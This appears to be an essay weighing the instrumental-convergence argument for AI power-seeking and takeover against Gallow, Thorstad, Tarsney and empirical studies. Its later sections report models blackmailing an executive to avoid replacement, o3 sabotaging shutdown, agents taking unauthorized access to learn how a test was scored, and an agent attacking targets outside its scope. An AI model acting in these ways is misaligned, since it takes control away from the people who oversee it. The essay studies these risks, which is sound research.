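All the agents that broke into Hugging Face could plan, and they gained unauthorized access mostly to find out how a test was scored. A misalignment catastrophe requires planners with much more ambitious goals. Even if transformative AI will certainly include strategic planners, so that P(A|T) is 1, one could still doubt that they would try to gain power over people.

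The main argument that planners would seek power is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with most goals, so capable planners will probably pursue it whatever their goals are. A planner would also have a reason to work against people, because they want resources too and could switch it off.

### Useful to have, costly to get

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims in this argument, that having power would be useful for most goals and that a rational agent will probably pursue it. Bostrom infers the second from the first, and Gallow thinks this is a mistake. Gallow gives himself as an example. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail.

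Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Advanced technology and plentiful resources might help her deliver milk, but getting them would delay the delivery, so it would be irrational for her to pursue them. Her errand is much like one of Drexler's bounded tasks, but Gallow's point also covers goals without a deadline. Getting power usually requires giving something up, and an agent has to compare what it would give up with its alternatives.

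Some people reply that a superintelligence could get power while giving up very little. Gallow answers that how much an agent gives up depends on what it wants, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. A system that wants to calculate the digits of pi might strongly prefer not to stop, even for a minute, to seek power. This is a fair point about preferences, but a more capable system would also need less time to get power and be less likely to fail, which makes seeking power more worthwhile for most goals that power helps with.

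### What random goals favour

Gallow then asks what we could predict about Sia if we knew nothing about her desires. He treats her desires as drawn at random, with every possible future having the same expected appeal to her and her liking for one future being independent of her liking for another. In a single choice between two acts, she is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is watering the plants. When she has more options or chooses in several stages, he finds three weak biases in her choices.

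Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result is worth whatever she thinks of that result. An act with two equally likely results is worth the average of the two, which is less likely to be extreme. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of values for the uncertain act is 1/√2, or about 71%, of the spread for the certain one. The certain act is therefore more often the best of several options (and more often the worst). Gallow doubts that this favours seizing power, since the outcome of a fight with humanity would be very hard to predict.

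She also leans towards choices that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for any of four others, she waits unless today's is the best of the five, so with random desires she waits 80% of the time. This tendency differs from a drive to survive, because it can favour risking death. Suppose she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, choose again. Playing opens up more possible choices, so with random desires she is more likely to play.

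Finally, she leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose she could choose between two outcomes with her present desires, but would certainly choose the first if she changed them. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her only one, so she keeps them about two-thirds of the time if all the outcomes are equally likely to appeal to her. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the general idea that rational agents preserve their goals in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal.

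None of these biases makes a takeover likely. Gallow notes that people asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but are very unlikely to choose either. Sia might remove people because they could shut her down, or keep them because dealing with other agents creates more choices. Gallow concludes that the biases may give some reason to worry but don't make catastrophe the default outcome.

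### A tree with three endings

A theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) seems more favourable to the argument. The paper represents a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each state of the world. The power of a position is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged across many possible reward functions.

A small decision tree shows the idea. If the agent goes left, it shuts down and stays off, in state A. If it goes right, it stays on and can then choose B or C. Suppose the three endings have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six possibilities:

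| A (off) | B | C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Right is best in four of the six rows. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns each row where left is best into one where right is best. Right is also best in the remaining two rows, where C has the highest reward. If right led to nine endings instead of two, it would be best 90% of the time. The branches also differ in power. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the average reward is 1/2 for being off and 2/3 for the better of B and C.

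The general theorem works by the same kind of swap. Any reward function's rewards can be assigned to different states in many ways. If one branch contains a copy of everything available in the other, at least as many of these assignments favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues mean this when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. Shutdown is one state an agent can never leave, while staying on usually leads to many possible states. Most reward functions therefore make avoiding shutdown the best choice for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future.

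The action that leads to more power isn't always the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is best only a third of the time. The same numbers arise if a traveller chooses between a long road through three towns and a short cut to two of them. The long road gives her more options, but if each town is equally likely to be her favourite, the short cut is better two-thirds of the time.

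Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, and that trained systems seldom act optimally. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, whereas the theorem gives equal weight to every version made by shuffling the rewards among states.

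### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad argues that a catastrophe requires many agents that would probably pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Pursuing power to a lesser degree is not enough. Most people want money, but hardly any want to rule the world, and few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people.

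He has three objections to using Turner's theorem to support this stronger claim. First, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. That helps explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. Turner's "power" is the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that only wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

The result also depends on how one draws the tree. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If going left in the tree above led to a choice of three dreams, left would be best 60% of the time. Either developers could make dangerous agents safe by offering them dreams, or a sensible agent would see that the dreams were much the same, in which case counting states would be a poor way to predict what it does.

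Finally, we can learn little from shuffled rewards about how an actual agent will behave. Thorstad uses himself as an example: he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values would favour one of the crimes, but he isn't law-abiding by luck, because his values came from a particular upbringing. Similarly, an AI's goals come from its training, which the theorem leaves out.

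This last objection is the most serious, because it applies to any prediction based on random goals. Someone who fears misalignment can reply that the argument doesn't need random goals if training often misses its target. Thorstad accepts that training will sometimes miss. But a misaligned system can be harmless, such as one that slightly overvalues green tea. The argument needs systems that have little aversion to disempowering people, or that value something else so highly that they would do it anyway.

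Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, doubts that language models will turn out like this, since they understand what people mean far better than the simple systems in most examples of bad goals. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no, because its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. But answering a question about morality is easier than acting on the answer when a task is at stake. Thorstad grants that a superintelligence might understand morality and not be moved by it, but insists that people who expect this have to argue for it.

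### When nearly everything is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original argument. He also assumes that we don't know the agent's goals, but his agents don't have to add up rewards over time as Turner's do. He measures power by the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and the range of probabilities it can give them. If one position offers every option that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get there.

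However, many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | If it can rule one out | If it can boost one |
|---|---|---|
| Content with any outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
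| Wants one outcome only | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The figures are each agent's chance of a result it likes. The easily pleased agent prefers to rule out the outcome it hates, while the demanding agent prefers to raise the chance of the outcome it wants. No ranking of the two positions by power could predict both choices. Tarsney proves that this problem is general, so in some situations instrumental convergence predicts nothing about an agent whose goals are unknown.

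The problem shrinks as an agent approaches total power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be very well placed whatever it wanted. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless seeking it would mean giving up a great deal or they can already expect to do very well without it. When an agent has many strong rivals, seeking power is dangerous and rules out other things it might want, such as a quiet life. The convergence argument is therefore much more worrying if one system could get far ahead of everyone else. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith similarly treats the chance of success as one of the main influences on whether a system goes rogue.

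One agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so accommodating that each could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's power. But agents that want different things and won't give way are at least partly in competition, and a misaligned AI and its developers would fit that description.

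### Goals that resemble human ones

Treating an AI's goals as random assumes we know nothing about them, but we know more than that. Developers train AI largely on human writing and sell it to human customers, so its goals may resemble human ones, and power helps with many of those. In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a commenter argues that AI systems will plausibly want to preserve themselves, because humans roughly do, current AI seems to a little, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't.

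On this view, the milk errand is unusual. If a company gives its agent the goal of growing sales for ten years, money and influence would help the agent throughout that time. Thorstad's objection about shuffled rewards doesn't apply, because the prediction is based on what people are likely to ask for and train.

But an AI with human-like goals might also have human scruples. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AI systems might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. They compare AI systems to states, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. The comparison is less reassuring about disempowerment, since states have often conquered their neighbours and ruled them for centuries. An AI with human-like goals might therefore seek ordinary kinds of power more often than a random agent would, and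 seek extinction less often. Researchers can test how well its scruples hold up under pressure.

### Blackmail and shutdown

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies, with harmless business goals. In one scenario, the model's goal conflicts with the company's new direction, and the model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and went ahead anyway. Their behaviour weakens the reassurance Thorstad takes from GPT-4o's answer, because these models understood the moral objection too.

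Anthropic then separated the two pressures and found that either alone could cause harmful behaviour. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even when their goals didn't conflict with the company's. This is the study's best evidence for something like self-preservation.

The high rates don't show how often models would do this at work, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their position and put the compromising information where the models would easily find it. When told to consider whether it was in a test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

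Palisade Research ran a simpler experiment in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). A model solving a series of easy maths problems learned partway through that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, offered another explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The model had been told to finish the problems and might have treated the shutdown as an obstacle. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems, every model they tested, including o3, complied every time. Palisade later reported that clearer instructions greatly affected the results, but that some models still sabotaged the shutdown in some versions of the test.

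The critics are probably right about much of the original result, since a system resisting shutdown in order to survive shouldn't comply because of one clarifying sentence. But their explanation still leaves some risk, because a model that resists shutdown only to finish its work is hard to stop while it is working, and real instructions are often ambiguous. The 2026 tests in which GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope show that clarification doesn't always work.

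### A wrong goal or a mess

A system that fails differently every time would have trouble taking over anything. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models' failures look like steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like incoherence. The researchers gave a model the same task many times and split its error into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which changes from run to run:

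incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 units. One system recommends 14 every time, so its bias is 4 and its variance and incoherence are both 0. Another recommends 6 half the time and 14 the other half, so its bias is 0, its variance is 16 and its incoherence is 1. Both have an average squared error of 16, but only the first behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong number.

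Across the tasks and models in the study, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of size varied, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the persistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

This is evidence against the view that every gain in capability makes AI a more single-minded agent. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while bias stays the same. If bias² stays at 4 while variance rises from 4 to 12, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. An agent with a stable bad aim might also try different methods in different runs, which could look like variance in the results. Coherence may also come from the setup around a model. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face used shared notes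 to keep their projects going for days.

### Taking access and keeping it

The experiments and incidents mostly show systems taking what they need for their current task, such as a set of maths problems or a security exercise. Anthropic's replacement scenario comes closest to showing a longer-term motive, because the model was acting to secure its own future, but it was responding to an immediate threat and had the means to resist readily available. None of these cases shows a model quietly building up resources for later when nothing was threatening it.

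To disempower humanity permanently, a system would have to keep the power it took, use it to gain more, and hold on to it after people noticed. Brief gains in power can do serious damage, but they don't add up in the same way. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agents carry out a million tasks a month and take unauthorised access for an hour in 1% of them. About 14 agents would have such access at any moment, and that number would be the same a year later. If one in a hundred of the agents that took access kept it indefinitely, the number would grow by 100 a month and reach about 1,200 after a year.

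So the current evidence supports the last steps of the misalignment argument less than the blackmail figures might suggest. It does show that models will sometimes override people to finish a job, which makes the length of the job important. An agent with a job that never ends, such as defending a bank's network, always has a use for the access it took. Even if it overrode people only to do its job, it could have a reason to hold on to power for years.
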